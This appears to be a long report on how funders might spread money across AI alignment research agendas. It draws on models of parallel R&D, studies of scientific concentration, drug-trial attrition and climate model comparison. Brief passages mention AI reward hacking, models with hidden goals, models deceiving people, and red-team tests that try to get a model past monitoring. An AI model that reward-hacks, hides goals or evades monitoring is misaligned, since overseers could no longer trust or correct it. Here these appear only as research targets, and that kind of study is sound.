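Building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second makes it less likely that the developer has to finish a poor design. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs $1 million, which makes building three at once the best of his parallel plans. In the last row of the table, Scherer added a plan Nelson had not considered, which is to build one prototype at a time and stop at the first good one. This plan costs least and takes longest. On these figures, it beats every parallel plan if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

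In an earlier RAND Corporation memo, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found the case for parallel projects clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. If a prototype in his example cost $40 million instead of $10 million, a second one would add $28 million to the expected cost and save only seven months. Tight budgets also weaken the case for parallel work. *Dynamic R&D Investment Policies* considers a company that cannot afford to run two projects and also speed one up. If one project is clearly ahead early on, the company will probably do better to shelve the backup and spend the money on speeding up the leader.

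When each attempt is a long shot, a mixture of the two strategies can work best. Scherer modelled experiments that cost $1,000 each and have a 1% chance of success, where a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the experiments must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, with a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. With two annual rounds, the best plan allows for up to 174 experiments, because an early success makes the second round unnecessary, and the chance of at least one success rises to 83%. More than two rounds added little profit. Scherer assumed that the trials were independent, and warned that this assumption can fail if one organisation runs them all and favours certain broad approaches. A field with one dominant outside funder has the same problem.

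In alignment research, the closest equivalent to a prototype is an experiment on an existing model. There is reason to run agendas in parallel, both because many such experiments are cheap and because delay could be extremely harmful. American officials had the same concern about delay when they backed several ways of making material for an atomic bomb. But if the experiments, unlike Nelson's test flights, don't show which designs are good, the funder pays for several prototypes and then picks one at random.

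### The chance of success by a deadline

The simplest model of timing assumes that researchers have the same chance of solving a problem every year, however long they have already worked on it. If a field solves half its problems in 30 years, the chance that it solves a given problem within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/30). That chance is about 7% for three years and 21% for ten. If researchers work s times as fast, st replaces t in the formula.

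| Speed of research | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 7% | 21% |
| 2 times | 13% | 37% |
| 5 times | 29% | 69% |
| 10 times | 50% | 90% |

These gains depend on all the work speeding up. If half the time goes on tests that can't be sped up, making everything else ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.8, and the three-year chance is about 12%. If AI doubles the speed of alignment research but also halves the time left, the chance stays at 7%.

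A constant yearly chance of success is hard to believe for a single problem, because it implies that twenty years of failure are no evidence that the problem is difficult. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different model for one-off problems whose difficulty people cannot guess even to within a factor of ten. He assumes that a problem takes a fixed but unknown amount of work, somewhere between x and y, and that each doubling within this range is equally likely to contain the amount required. The chance of success by the time researchers have done z units of work is log(z/x)/log(y/x). Each doubling of the total work adds the same chance, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

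Researchers who have done z units of work without success can rule out every difficulty below z. Their chance of succeeding by the time the total reaches z′ is log(z′/z)/log(y/z), where y is the most work the problem could need. For example, if y is a million researcher-years, a young field that has done 2,000 and adds 1,000 a year has a 15% chance of solving the problem within three years. An old field that has done 50,000 and adds work at the same rate has a 2% chance. On this model, the early years of an older field are a better guide to alignment than its later decades. The estimate doesn't depend much on the upper limit, since raising it to ten million lowers the 15% only to 11%.

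Cotton-Barratt points out that some problems are impossible, which would reduce all these figures. He also describes a related model, the Pareto distribution, in which the next unit of work has an α/z chance of success. He suggests estimating α from a broad range of solved problems, but survivorship bias in that sample would probably make alignment look too easy.

When an approach fails, researchers may not know whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, shows that researchers who know how difficult the problem is should give each new approach the same amount of work and then drop it for good, but that those who don't know should sometimes return to an earlier approach. In one of Wu's numerical examples, a researcher spends 1.06 units of time on each of two approaches in turn, then divides her effort between them before looking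 for a third. The second failure suggests that the problem is hard, which makes it more likely that the first approach was sound and needed more time.

Wu's result is a reason to reconsider an unfashionable agenda when its replacements also stall. The result doesn't justify optimism about the old agenda, though, because the same failures lower the rate at which the researcher should expect it to succeed.

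### Values that have to come from other fields

None of these models includes figures for alignment. Researchers can estimate some of these figures directly, for example by listing the assumptions behind each agenda, but most have to come at least partly from a field used for comparison.

| Unknown quantity | Effect on the advice | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one agenda works | If success is valuable enough, a lower chance favours backing more agendas | Fields that record their failures, such as drug development |
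| How often agendas fail together | Frequent joint failure makes extra agendas nearly worthless | Groups that model the same thing separately, such as climate modellers |
| Whether one success is enough | If every part must work, money should go to the weakest | Computer security |
| Staff needed before an agenda produces anything | A high minimum favours fewer, larger grants | Wartime programmes and company laboratories |
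| How much early tests reveal | Weak tests remove most of the benefit of parallel work | Attrition between stages of drug trials |
| Years needed, and the share that AI can shorten | Together these set the chance of meeting a deadline | Long searches, including unfinished ones such as fusion |

A success rate is an especially poor guide to how often agendas fail together. In both of the opening examples where one success is enough, 10% of agendas succeed. If the agendas are independent, 65% of problems get at least one solution. If they share an assumption, only 20% do, and those problems get about five solutions each. A historian who counted successful projects would find the same 10% in both fields. To tell them apart, the historian would need records of many problems that people tackled in several ways, including the failed attempts.

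## Statistical studies of the life sciences and computer science

Kitcher imagined chemists who crowd onto the popular method, and Zollman imagined medical researchers who share their results and agree too soon. To find out whether real scientists behave like this, economists and sociologists have analysed the records of millions of papers. Many of these papers come from the life sciences, where public databases list each paper's topic and authors and often the grant that funded it. Advocates of diverse research funding often cite these studies, but none of them measures how often a field solves the problems it sets out to solve.

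### Subfields that lose a leading scientist

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because it converts them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in academic biomedicine. From 12,935 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, and examined what happened to the topics those scientists had worked on.

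Research topics grow and fade anyway, so Azoulay and colleagues needed a control group as well as a comparison of each topic before and after the death. They took each paper that the scientist had led in the last five years of life, and used software from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, to find other papers on closely related subjects. Each set of related papers counted as a subfield and had 76 papers on average at the time of the death. They built control subfields in the same way, starting from papers in the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations and were led by scientists of similar age who were still alive. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had led a 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores. One of its controls was a paper on hepatitis C, led by Alan Perelson and published in *Science* the same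 year.

This produced 3,076 subfields that lost a star and 31,142 controls that did not. The table shows the change in yearly output after a star's death, relative to the controls and excluding the star's own papers.

| Papers in the subfield | Change relative to controls |
|---|---|
| All papers | +5.2% (may be chance) |
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |
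| By everyone else, among the least-cited quarter | −3% (may be chance) |

The 8.6% difference reflects a slower decline in papers by non-collaborators where a star had died. Output in both groups of subfields had been falling since a peak about two years before the death. The extra papers came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, not from the star's established rivals. The outsiders worked on the subfield's central questions, but drew on newer research and on ideas from elsewhere.

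Few of the stars could have kept outsiders out directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Consistent with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by only 4% after the death of a less-cited one. Surviving colleagues may also have kept outsiders away. Among the most eminent stars, papers by non-collaborators did not detectably rise where former co-authors had recently served on grant panels. These comparisons between subfields are only correlations, because the subfields may differ in other ways.

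The design gives good evidence that a star's death changes who works on a topic, but not that science gains overall. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so they must have written less about something else, and nobody knows how valuable that work would have been. The comparison also covers only the end of a star's career, so it leaves out any earlier contributions, such as founding the subfield that outsiders were later deterred from entering.

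In the abstract of their working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". They dropped that sentence from the published abstract, and in the article they declined to draw policy conclusions. They added that a dominant figure may help a new field by getting people to build on shared assumptions and methods.

### Independent groups and reliable results

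Concentration can also affect whether results are true. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) collected 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a human gene, and checked them against LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots measured how thousands of compounds change gene activity in many types of cell. A claim counted as replicated if the measured effect was in the same direction.

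The direction of effect reported in the literature matched the robots' results for 55.6% of claims, only slightly more than the 50.3% expected by chance. The figure was 60.4% for effects that the robots found consistently across cell types, doses and durations.

The result about centralisation comes from a much smaller sample of 2,493 claims that were supported by several papers and had consistent effects in the robot experiments. For each claim, Danchev and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every author wrote the same number of papers about the claim and rises as a few authors write more of them. The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were 0.36 times the odds for the least centralised, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.48. If 75% of the least centralised claims replicated, about 52% of the most centralised would.

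Papers that shared authors reported the same direction 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. A group whose papers nearly always agree with each other, but less often with the robots' results, may be repeating an error or leaving contrary results unpublished.

In *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a different explanation, that outside laboratories may prefer to repeat the results that hold most generally. Claims with many independent papers would then replicate more often even if independence did not make them more reliable.

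Evans replied that outside laboratories could hardly know which claims were right before they started work. Danchev added that if outsiders were avoiding weak claims, the original groups should have published conflicting results about those claims, and they rarely did. This supports the suspicion that close-knit groups confirm their own mistakes, but it doesn't rule out selection, because outside laboratories could try a claim, fail to reproduce it and publish nothing, leaving independent papers only on sound claims. Danchev accepted that the findings show only an association.

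Someone deciding which published claims to trust can use the association without knowing its cause, but a funder who wants to change how researchers work needs to know the cause. Paying more laboratories to study a false claim may show that it is false, but will not make it true.

An experimenter can avoid the selection problem by deciding who communicates with whom. Brackbill and Centola did this in 16 data science competitions (*Impact of network structure on collective learning*, 2020). Groups whose networks spread information less efficiently consistently found better solutions. But the participants switched only to solutions that were better than their own, which requires a trustworthy score that people comparing alignment methods for future systems don't have.

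A further weakness of replication rates is that repeat experiments nearly always differ from the original in some way, such as their equipment or procedures, and each version may have its own chance of confirming the result. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (Buzbas and Devezer, 2026) shows mathematically that if researchers record only one yes or no for each version, they cannot tell how much those chances vary. A replication rate of 50% could mean that every version has an even chance, or that half always succeed and half always fail.

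Repeating a single version many times doesn't solve the problem, because that version may be unusual. Let μ be the average replication rate across versions, and let ρ measure how much the rate varies between them, from 0 to 1. However many repeats researchers run, the variance of the estimate of μ is at least μ(1 − μ)ρ. If μ is 50% and ρ is 0.1, the standard error is at least about 16 percentage points.

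By this argument, the 55.6% in Danchev's study is a poor measure of how reliable biomedicine is, because it averages results for thousands of different drugs and genes. The comparison between centralised and decentralised claims is more reliable because the same robots tested both, although the two sets may still contain different kinds of claims.

### Cautious choices and large fields

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Evans and two colleagues studied how biomedical researchers choose what to work on. They treated chemical knowledge as a network in which each discovery adds a link. They inferred from 30 years of papers and patents that researchers mostly add links around molecules already considered important, and have become more cautious over time. Drug companies likewise concentrate on the same biological targets. This caution produces the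 steady output that a career requires, but in simulations, researchers explored a mature network much faster if they took more risks and published their failures.

*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* supports the same conclusion. Scientists connect only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and they connect facts faster if those facts were already close together in the citation network. Caution may be one reason, but researchers may also lack the money to try the other combinations, or may have tried many that failed.

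In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and Evans looked instead at the size of fields. They analysed 90 million papers and concluded that as a field publishes more, it becomes harder for new papers to displace established ones. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, by an immunologist with over fifty years in the field, describes this result as ossification and connects it with information overload in immunology. But established papers could also keep their place because they are right, so a stable list of classics does not by itself show that progress has slowed.

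Chu and Evans also used a disruption index, meant to identify papers that replace earlier ideas. The index sorts later papers into those that cite a given paper but none of its references (i), those that cite both (j), and those that cite only the references (k). The score is (i − j)/(i + j + k). Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that it measures citing habits. A paper cited by only three others, two of which cite none of its references, can score 0.33 without being a breakthrough.

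Larrègue and Gingras also reanalysed the data behind a 2026 article in *Science* that used the index to argue that older scientists are less disruptive. Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive countries, with more than 55% of their papers scoring above zero, compared with 27% for China, possibly because researchers in small or poorly funded systems cite differently, for instance by replacing international references with local ones.

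This criticism does not undermine the main results on star scientists, because Azoulay and colleagues used the index only in a supplementary check, which suggested that the newcomers' papers did not overturn earlier work. But their evidence that those papers were valuable is still a citation count, and Larrègue and Gingras repeat an old warning that researchers have no accepted theory of why scientists cite what they do. Because citations partly reflect how fashionable a topic is, they are an especially awkward measure for a funder considering unfashionable work.

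### Narrowing attention in computer science

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence closest to alignment in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025, took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract, and calculated the Gini coefficient of keyword frequencies for each year. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 for decades, then rose to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025. The rise began the year researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

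Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%, so the share on all other topics fell from 60% to under 45%. Computer science narrowed in relative terms, but if the total number of papers grew by more than about a third, the rest of the field still published more than before.

Lu and colleagues also labelled each author, year by year, as working mainly on AI, systems or theory. They counted 918,862 changes of label, of which 53.8% were moves into AI. That share is less dramatic than it sounds, because it covers the whole period since 1990 and because anyone who leaves systems or theory can move to only two other fields, one of which is AI.

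Lu and colleagues treated each noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. An idea becomes active when at least ten papers use the noun in each of two successive years, and it stops being active after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and again after the Transformer, and declined each time. The number of active ideas later fell below the growth curve they had fitted to it, by a little after AlexNet and by a lot after the Transformer. They found the same cycle in structural biology after two major advances there. They conclude that a bigger breakthrough draws more attention and so depletes the variety of ideas from which researchers would build the next one.

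That conclusion goes further than the data. Lu and colleagues did not test whether narrower attention leads to fewer breakthroughs, and three cases (AlexNet, the Transformer and large language models) would be too few to test it. By their own dates, large language models arrived around 2022, when attention had been narrowing for five years, and the AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems came later. AI also gained more new ideas and lost fewer than the rest of computer science did. Some ideas counted as dead may still be in use under another name, because researchers often settle on one name for a thing and drop the others.

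Researchers can write about a narrow subject while drawing on distant ideas. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) studied 47,959 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, the average paper came to cover a narrower range of topics, though computer science hardly changed. The range of knowledge that papers cited stayed about the same or widened slightly. The study measured individual papers, so a whole field could still converge if everyone cited the same wide range of work.

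Convergence may be efficient. Once one approach clearly works, most people should probably develop it, and in Kitcher's model everyone works on one method if it is far enough ahead. Lu and colleagues reply that a field can pursue its best approach and still keep the variety that a successor will need. Nobody can tell in advance where the next breakthrough will start, and neural networks were a minority interest for decades. This is a good reason to keep working on some alternatives, but it is equally good whether the Gini coefficient is 0.26 or 0.33, and it doesn't help decide how much to spend on them.

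Lu and colleagues also simulated a rule, which several AI conferences now use, that requires people who submit more papers to review more. The stronger the rule, the more the accepted papers clustered around the tastes of the five most prolific of 100 simulated scientists. Much of this clustering is due to the model's settings, in which reviewers gave a paper's distance from their own taste 7.5 times as much weight as its distance from the author's expertise, the model's proxy for quality. Lu and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not a prediction.

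### Mechanisms that alignment shares

Most of this evidence comes from academic biomedicine, which has thousands of small, fairly separate subfields. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. They also say it is an open question whether the findings hold for industrial research, which is relevant here because many alignment researchers work at companies.

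Many alignment experiments on existing models are also easier to repeat than ordinary biomedical experiments, since outsiders can rerun them on openly released models. Robots could test thousands of drug claims at once, but Danchev and colleagues note that exact repeats of ordinary biomedical experiments are rare, partly because they cost too much.

The mechanism that applies best to alignment is a group confirming its own results. The field is small, its researchers share methods, and none of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an outside check of its central claim. Whether or not Gelman is right about drug research, a funder can get useful information by having an unconnected team repeat an important experiment, preferably with a different method. In Danchev's data, independent methods predicted replication about as strongly as independent authors did (odds ratios of 6.3 for each), but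 the two overlapped too much to separate their effects.

Evans co-authored the studies of drug claims, research choices, large fields and computer science, so these four papers are not fully independent evidence for diversity.

Alignment research probably shares the caution that Rzhetsky and colleagues found. Braun complains of the same incentive, that jobs and grants favour unambitious problems, and company secrecy makes it harder to publish failures. Funding some risky projects on condition that researchers publish the results, whatever they are, would address both problems.

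It is less clear that prominent people keep outsiders away from alignment. The field has famous figures and one dominant outside funder, but it is also young, and a young field may benefit from shared assumptions. The biomedical evidence gives more support to recruiting outsiders than to reducing the influence of insiders, because newcomers with ideas from elsewhere wrote the highly cited papers. Such newcomers leave other work behind, but this matters less in alignment, because a funder who brings mathematicians into the field wants them to do that.

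Alignment research is too small a field to ossify in the way Chu and Evans describe. But it is as concentrated as AI as a whole, because most of its experiments use the language models that companies now sell. If a successor to the Transformer worked very differently, alignment methods that look unrelated today could fail together. We cannot tell from Lu and colleagues' data how likely that is. Theory that does not depend on any particular model design offers some protection, but very few people work on it.

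## Success and failure records in drug development

The records of drug developers show how often researchers reach a practical goal, which counts of papers and citations cannot do. Every drug has to pass a similar series of tests, and sponsors have had to report their trials since 2007 in the United States and 2022 in the European Union. *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* (Conter and Ion) uses two commercial databases that cover about 400,000 trials and more than 100,000 drugs, including those that failed. Probably no other kind of research has such a complete count of its failures, so drug development is an obvious place to look for a base rate.

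### The phases and their pass rates

Developers first test a drug in the laboratory and on animals. If it looks promising, they test it on people in three phases. In Phase I they give it to a small group to check that it is safe and to find the right dose. In Phase II they give it to a larger group of patients to see whether it works. In Phase III they try to confirm the result in a much larger group and compare the drug with standard treatment. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve it.

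| Stage | Pass rate, Citeline, 2014–2023 | Pass rate, drug–disease pairs, about three decades | Average trial length | Average cost per drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 70.6% | 1.2 years | $25 million |
| Phase II | 28% | 46.8% | 2.5 years | $59 million |
| Phase III | 55% | 63.0%, including filing | 2.4 years | $255 million |
| Regulatory filing | 92% | | | |
| Phase I to approval | 6.7% | 20.8% | | |

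Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* is the source of the Citeline rates. Norstella owns Citeline, which collects data on drug trials. The other figures are from Conter and Ion, who took the costs from a survey covering 106 drugs. The costs are in 2013 dollars.

More drugs fail in Phase II than in any other phase because it is the first real test of whether they work. The regulator rejects only 8% of the drugs that reach it. Companies drop nearly all the failing drugs themselves, knowing what evidence the regulator will demand.

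Pass rates have fallen, especially in Phase I, where they dropped from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the latest three years. Norstella attributes this partly to biological markers that show early that a drug isn't having the desired effect. A company that uses them to drop a failing drug in Phase I lowers its Phase I pass rate but saves the cost of a large trial. Harder diseases and crowded markets also contribute. Phase III pass rates have fallen too, which is more worrying because failures there cost the most.

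### Why one industry has several success rates

Conter and Ion report a success rate three times Norstella's, although both use databases from Citeline. For each pairing of a drug with a disease, they record the furthest phase it reached with any company in the United States, the European Union or Japan. If one company abandons a drug and another gets it approved for the same disease, the pairing counts as a success. For the United States alone, the rate is 17.5%.

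The data also cover a longer period, over which the recorded approval rate fell from about 40% for projects that began in 1998 to 17% for those that began in 2013. Some of that decline may not be real, because failed trials from before 2007 are more likely to be missing from the records.

*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts active ingredients rather than drug–disease pairs. Eighteen large companies tested 2,092 active ingredients between 2006 and 2022 and received 274 first approvals from the FDA. The companies' success rates averaged 14.3%. Under this method, a drug that fails against four diseases and works against a fifth counts as one success out of one, rather than one out of five.

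These choices greatly affect any estimate that borrows the success rate. Across ten independent projects, a success rate of 6.7% gives a 50% chance of at least one success, and a rate of 20.8% gives a 90% chance. The rate also varies by disease. Conter and Ion find that 8.4% of cancer projects that enter Phase I win approval, compared with 32.2% of projects against infections.

The overall success rate of 20.8% also leaves out the 60% of projects that fail in animal testing, because it counts only drugs that reached Phase I. Counting from the animal stage, the rate is 8.3%. Most alignment agendas are probably closer to that stage than to Phase I, since nobody has tried them on the systems they are meant for.

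Drug failures also include many projects that sponsors stopped for business or funding reasons, so a success rate of 6.7% doesn't mean that 93% of the ideas were wrong. Among trials that ended early, sponsors cited a business decision for over 8,300 and a lack of funding for 1,268, compared with 2,818 for a lack of efficacy and 1,623 for safety. Weak results may have led to some of the business decisions.

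Drug projects are terminated for lack of funding more often when stock markets are weak. Alignment research is similarly vulnerable because so much of its funding comes from wealth made from AI.

A company can also have a good strategy and a low success rate. AbbVie had the lowest rate of the 18 companies, at 8%, but it sold Humira, the most commercially successful drug of the period, with sales of nearly $200 billion.

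### What a funder gains from twenty drugs

Conter and Ion simulated funders who back different numbers of drugs. They drew finished projects at random from the records, noted which had succeeded, and assigned each project a typical trial cost. They repeated this 100,000 times for each portfolio size. The chance of no approvals was 79% with one drug and less than 1% with 20.

This is almost exactly what we would expect if drugs succeeded or failed independently, since 0.79²⁰ is 0.9%. But it does not show that they do. A random draw from a list of many thousands rarely includes several closely related drugs, so the result would be similar even if related drugs tended to fail together.

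A more optimistic conclusion in the study, that drugs have become less correlated on average, has the same problem. Conter and Ion base it on the variance in the number of approvals among 20 drugs, which fell from 4.79 for projects that started in 1998 to 2.85 for those that started in 2013. Independent drugs with the same approval rates would have variances of 4.80 and 2.83, so the fall is due to the lower approval rate and is not evidence about correlation.

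The average return rose from 0.57 approvals per billion dollars for portfolios of one drug to 1.05 for portfolios of 20, and hardly changed beyond that size. The rise comes from averaging ratios, as noted in a footnote to the study, and not from lower costs per approved drug in larger portfolios.

For example, suppose one drug fails after $100 million and another wins approval after $400 million. If a different funder backs each drug, one gets 0 approvals per billion dollars and the other gets 2.5, an average of 1.25. A single funder who backs both gets 2. In both cases, the total is one approval for $500 million. Backing more drugs makes a funder more likely to get an approval, but it doesn't lower the average cost of one.

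### Drugs that share a target

A drug's target is the molecule or process in the body that it acts on, and if the target is a poor choice, every drug aimed at it can fail. Companies tested 16 drugs that block the insulin-like growth factor 1 receptor in 183 trials, and all the trials failed. By contrast, after early trials confirmed the value of blocking PD-1 or its partner PD-L1, regulators approved at least nine antibodies that do so. Across the records, a drug's chance of approval is about nine percentage points higher when the approval rate of the other drugs for its target is ten points higher.

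Conter and Ion therefore ran a second simulation, in which they drew targets at random instead of drugs. For each target, they added every drug that started development that year, until the portfolio had 20 drugs. In all 16 years studied, returns varied between 11% and 52% more than in the ordinary portfolios. Average returns were lower in nine of those years. They think these clustered portfolios are closer to what companies hold, because each target takes specialised expertise.

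Companies have also crowded onto popular targets. The Gini coefficient for trials per target rose from 0.42 in 1998 to about 0.6 in recent years. But they also tried more new targets over the same period. In 2023, 65% of drugs in new trials had a target with no previously approved drug, up from 32% in 1993. An investor who avoids duplicates can now build a more varied portfolio than in 1998, despite the higher Gini coefficient. This is another reason not to treat the rising coefficient in computer science as proof that researchers have stopped exploring.

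### Megafunds

Few investors can afford to develop 20 drugs, let alone the larger number needed to make a profit likely. In *Commercializing Biomedical Research Through Securitization Techniques*, Fernandez, Stein and Lo (2012) proposed "megafunds" of $5 billion to $30 billion that would own many projects and raise much of their money by selling bonds.

"Commercializing biomedical research through securitization techniques" gives a simple example in which a project costs $200 million, takes ten years and has a 5% chance of producing a drug worth $12.3 billion. The expected return is 11.9% a year, but most investors would refuse a 95% chance of losing everything. A fund with 150 such projects would cost $30 billion. If the projects were independent, it would have a 99.95% chance of at least one success and a 99.6% chance of at least two, enough to repay $24.6 billion of bonds. The fund could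 therefore borrow from pension funds and insurers, which have far more money than venture capitalists but avoid large risks.

These odds depend on how often projects fail together. Fernandez and colleagues assumed a correlation of 20% between projects in a more realistic simulation of a cancer fund. Lo and Siah later looked for historical estimates for *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, found none, and assumed 20% again for rare diseases. Designers of diversified funds have had to guess this correlation, one of the numbers that matter most, even though hundreds of thousands of trials have been recorded.

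Nobody has yet launched a pure megafund, so the evidence for the idea comes mostly from simulations. In *The Health of Nations Fund*, Cho, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose a $12.5 billion version and describe a much smaller existing fund that put $108 million into late-stage products for diseases of poorer countries. They warn that past success rates will not hold exactly, because science and regulation change, and they present their results as scenarios rather than forecasts.

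### Sixty-four approaches to Alzheimer's disease

In 2014 Lo and three colleagues applied the idea to Alzheimer's disease. Most research on treatments had focused on one theory, that deposits of a protein called amyloid damage the brain. Two of the four, both Alzheimer's experts, listed 64 possible approaches covering a range of mechanisms, according to R&D World's *How a new approach to funding Alzheimer's research could pay off* (2014). Pursuing all of them would have cost $38.4 billion over 13 years.

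Alzforum reports that private investors could expect a return of about −14%. Lo thought a fund would need 150 or 200 projects to reduce the risk enough for private investors, but the experts had found only 64. The two experts had to estimate the odds and correlations by judgement, and their estimates implied a 13% chance that every project would fail.

The public's return would be much higher, because a useful drug would reduce what Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health programmes, spend on dementia care. Over 30 years, the expected public return was almost 11% a year if a drug slowed the disease and about 16% if it delayed onset by five years.

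The later history of amyloid drugs somewhat supports the case for alternatives. Antibodies that remove amyloid succeeded in mice but largely failed in people until recently, according to the Lifespan Research Institute. One of them, lecanemab, has since won full approval in the United States. But *Next‐generation Alzheimer's therapeutics* describes the slowing of cognitive decline from removing amyloid as minimal, after 30 years of research guided by the amyloid theory. The popular approach therefore had some value, but its results were disappointing. Nobody knows whether the alternatives would have done better, because they were not all funded.

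Alignment has a similar gap between private and public returns. A company can profit from a model that follows instructions more reliably, so it has reason to fund work on everyday faults such as reward hacking. It cannot charge everyone who benefits when a catastrophe is prevented. Public and philanthropic money is therefore most useful for work that guards against extreme failures and doesn't improve a product.

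### What would count as Phase II for alignment

Testing drugs in stages makes it much cheaper to back many of them. With the Citeline pass rates and the costs in the table, trials cost an average of about $86 million per drug that enters Phase I, because most drugs stop before the expensive third phase. If every drug had to go through all three phases, the average would be $339 million, and the same budget would cover about a quarter as many drugs.

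Alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent of these stages. A reasonable Phase II would be the first test of whether a method works under conditions its inventors did not choose. To test a method for detecting hidden goals, for example, one team could train ten models, give some of them a hidden goal, and ask another team to identify which ones have it. Both teams would agree in advance how many correct answers are needed to pass and how many false alarms are allowed, much as drug developers set endpoints before a trial. To test a control method, a hostile team could try to get a model past the monitoring. Such tests are harder to design for abstract theory until the theory makes a prediction about a real model.

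Phase III might have several independent teams repeat the test on the most capable models available and compare the method with the best existing one. These tests could be much quicker than drug trials because nobody has to wait for patients to get better or worse. The three phases of drug trials take six years on average, and ten for cancer drugs. The attrition rates of drug development are therefore more relevant to alignment than its timetable.

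A method could pass all these tests and still fail at the end. Of the drugs that pass Phase II, 45% fail Phase III, even though both phases involve patients. Alignment researchers have to extrapolate further, from current models to far more capable ones, so even a Phase III for alignment would resemble the tests of amyloid antibodies on mice. Every result would also be a surrogate endpoint, a substitute for the outcome researchers care about. Good behaviour on a test could turn out to be as weakly related to safety as clearing amyloid is to memory.

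Using several tests can make up for this only if they don't all have the same blind spot. Suppose a funder backs 20 agendas, two of which would work, and a test passes 90% of good methods and 30% of bad ones. On average, 1.8 good methods and 5.4 bad ones pass, so a quarter of those left are good. A second test with the same error rates but unrelated errors raises that share to half. If every method that passed the first test also passes the second, the share stays at a quarter, however many more such tests the funder adds.

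An alignment method also doesn't need a regulator's approval before an AI company can rely on it. Funders can partly make up for this by agreeing on tests before they make a grant and releasing the money in stages. Fernandez and colleagues describe how small drug companies tend to keep developing their few compounds until the money runs out, because people's livelihoods depend on them. An organisation founded to pursue one alignment agenda has the same incentive, which funders would also have to deal with. A funder with many agendas can drop one more easily, especially if the researchers can move to another.

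### Whether agendas are as separable as drugs

A drug is a fixed molecule, so a failed trial is fairly clear evidence against it. Alignment researchers can change their method after a bad result and keep the agenda's name. This gives a promising idea more chances, but it also means an agenda may never officially fail, which makes an attrition rate hard to calculate.

Alignment agendas also depend on each other more than most drugs do. Researchers may use interpretability tools to check whether a training method worked, so a flaw in the tools could make both agendas look successful. But developers can apply several methods to the same model, so a funder doesn't always have to choose only one.

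Lo and Siah recommend that a fund limit how many of its projects treat the same group of diseases or act on the same family of targets. In alignment, the closest equivalent of a shared drug target is a shared assumption, so a funder could limit how much money depends on any one assumption, such as models being poor at deceiving people without practice. Sorting projects by assumption is harder than sorting drugs by target, because researchers often leave their assumptions unstated and may disagree about which ones a research agenda needs.

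## Climate model comparison projects

Climate scientists already do the kind of sorting that alignment funders would find difficult. They have to judge dozens of rival models, many with shared assumptions, before they can observe the late twenty-first-century climate they want to predict. A government deciding where to build sea walls can't wait until 2100 to learn which model was right.

Since 1995, climate scientists have compared their models mainly through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres run the same experiments on their own models and publish the results in a common format. This approach is attractive for alignment because alignment researchers have to judge methods before the systems that matter most exist, much as climate scientists have to judge models before the climate they project arrives.

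### How the project works

A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere, oceans and land into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move through it. Research centres build their models differently and get different results. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has every centre use the same inputs and conditions, so that scientists can see where the models agree and differ.

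To take part, a centre must run a few compulsory experiments. In one, modellers hold conditions at their 1850 levels for a century or more, which shows how far the model drifts when those conditions stay constant. In another they suddenly quadruple the carbon dioxide in the air, and in a third they raise it by 1% a year. Scientists use the quadrupling run to estimate climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide doubled. Anyone can download the results, so a researcher without a supercomputer can study all the models together.

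Other experiments are optional. Groups of scientists design them to answer particular questions, and CMIP currently works with 40 such groups.

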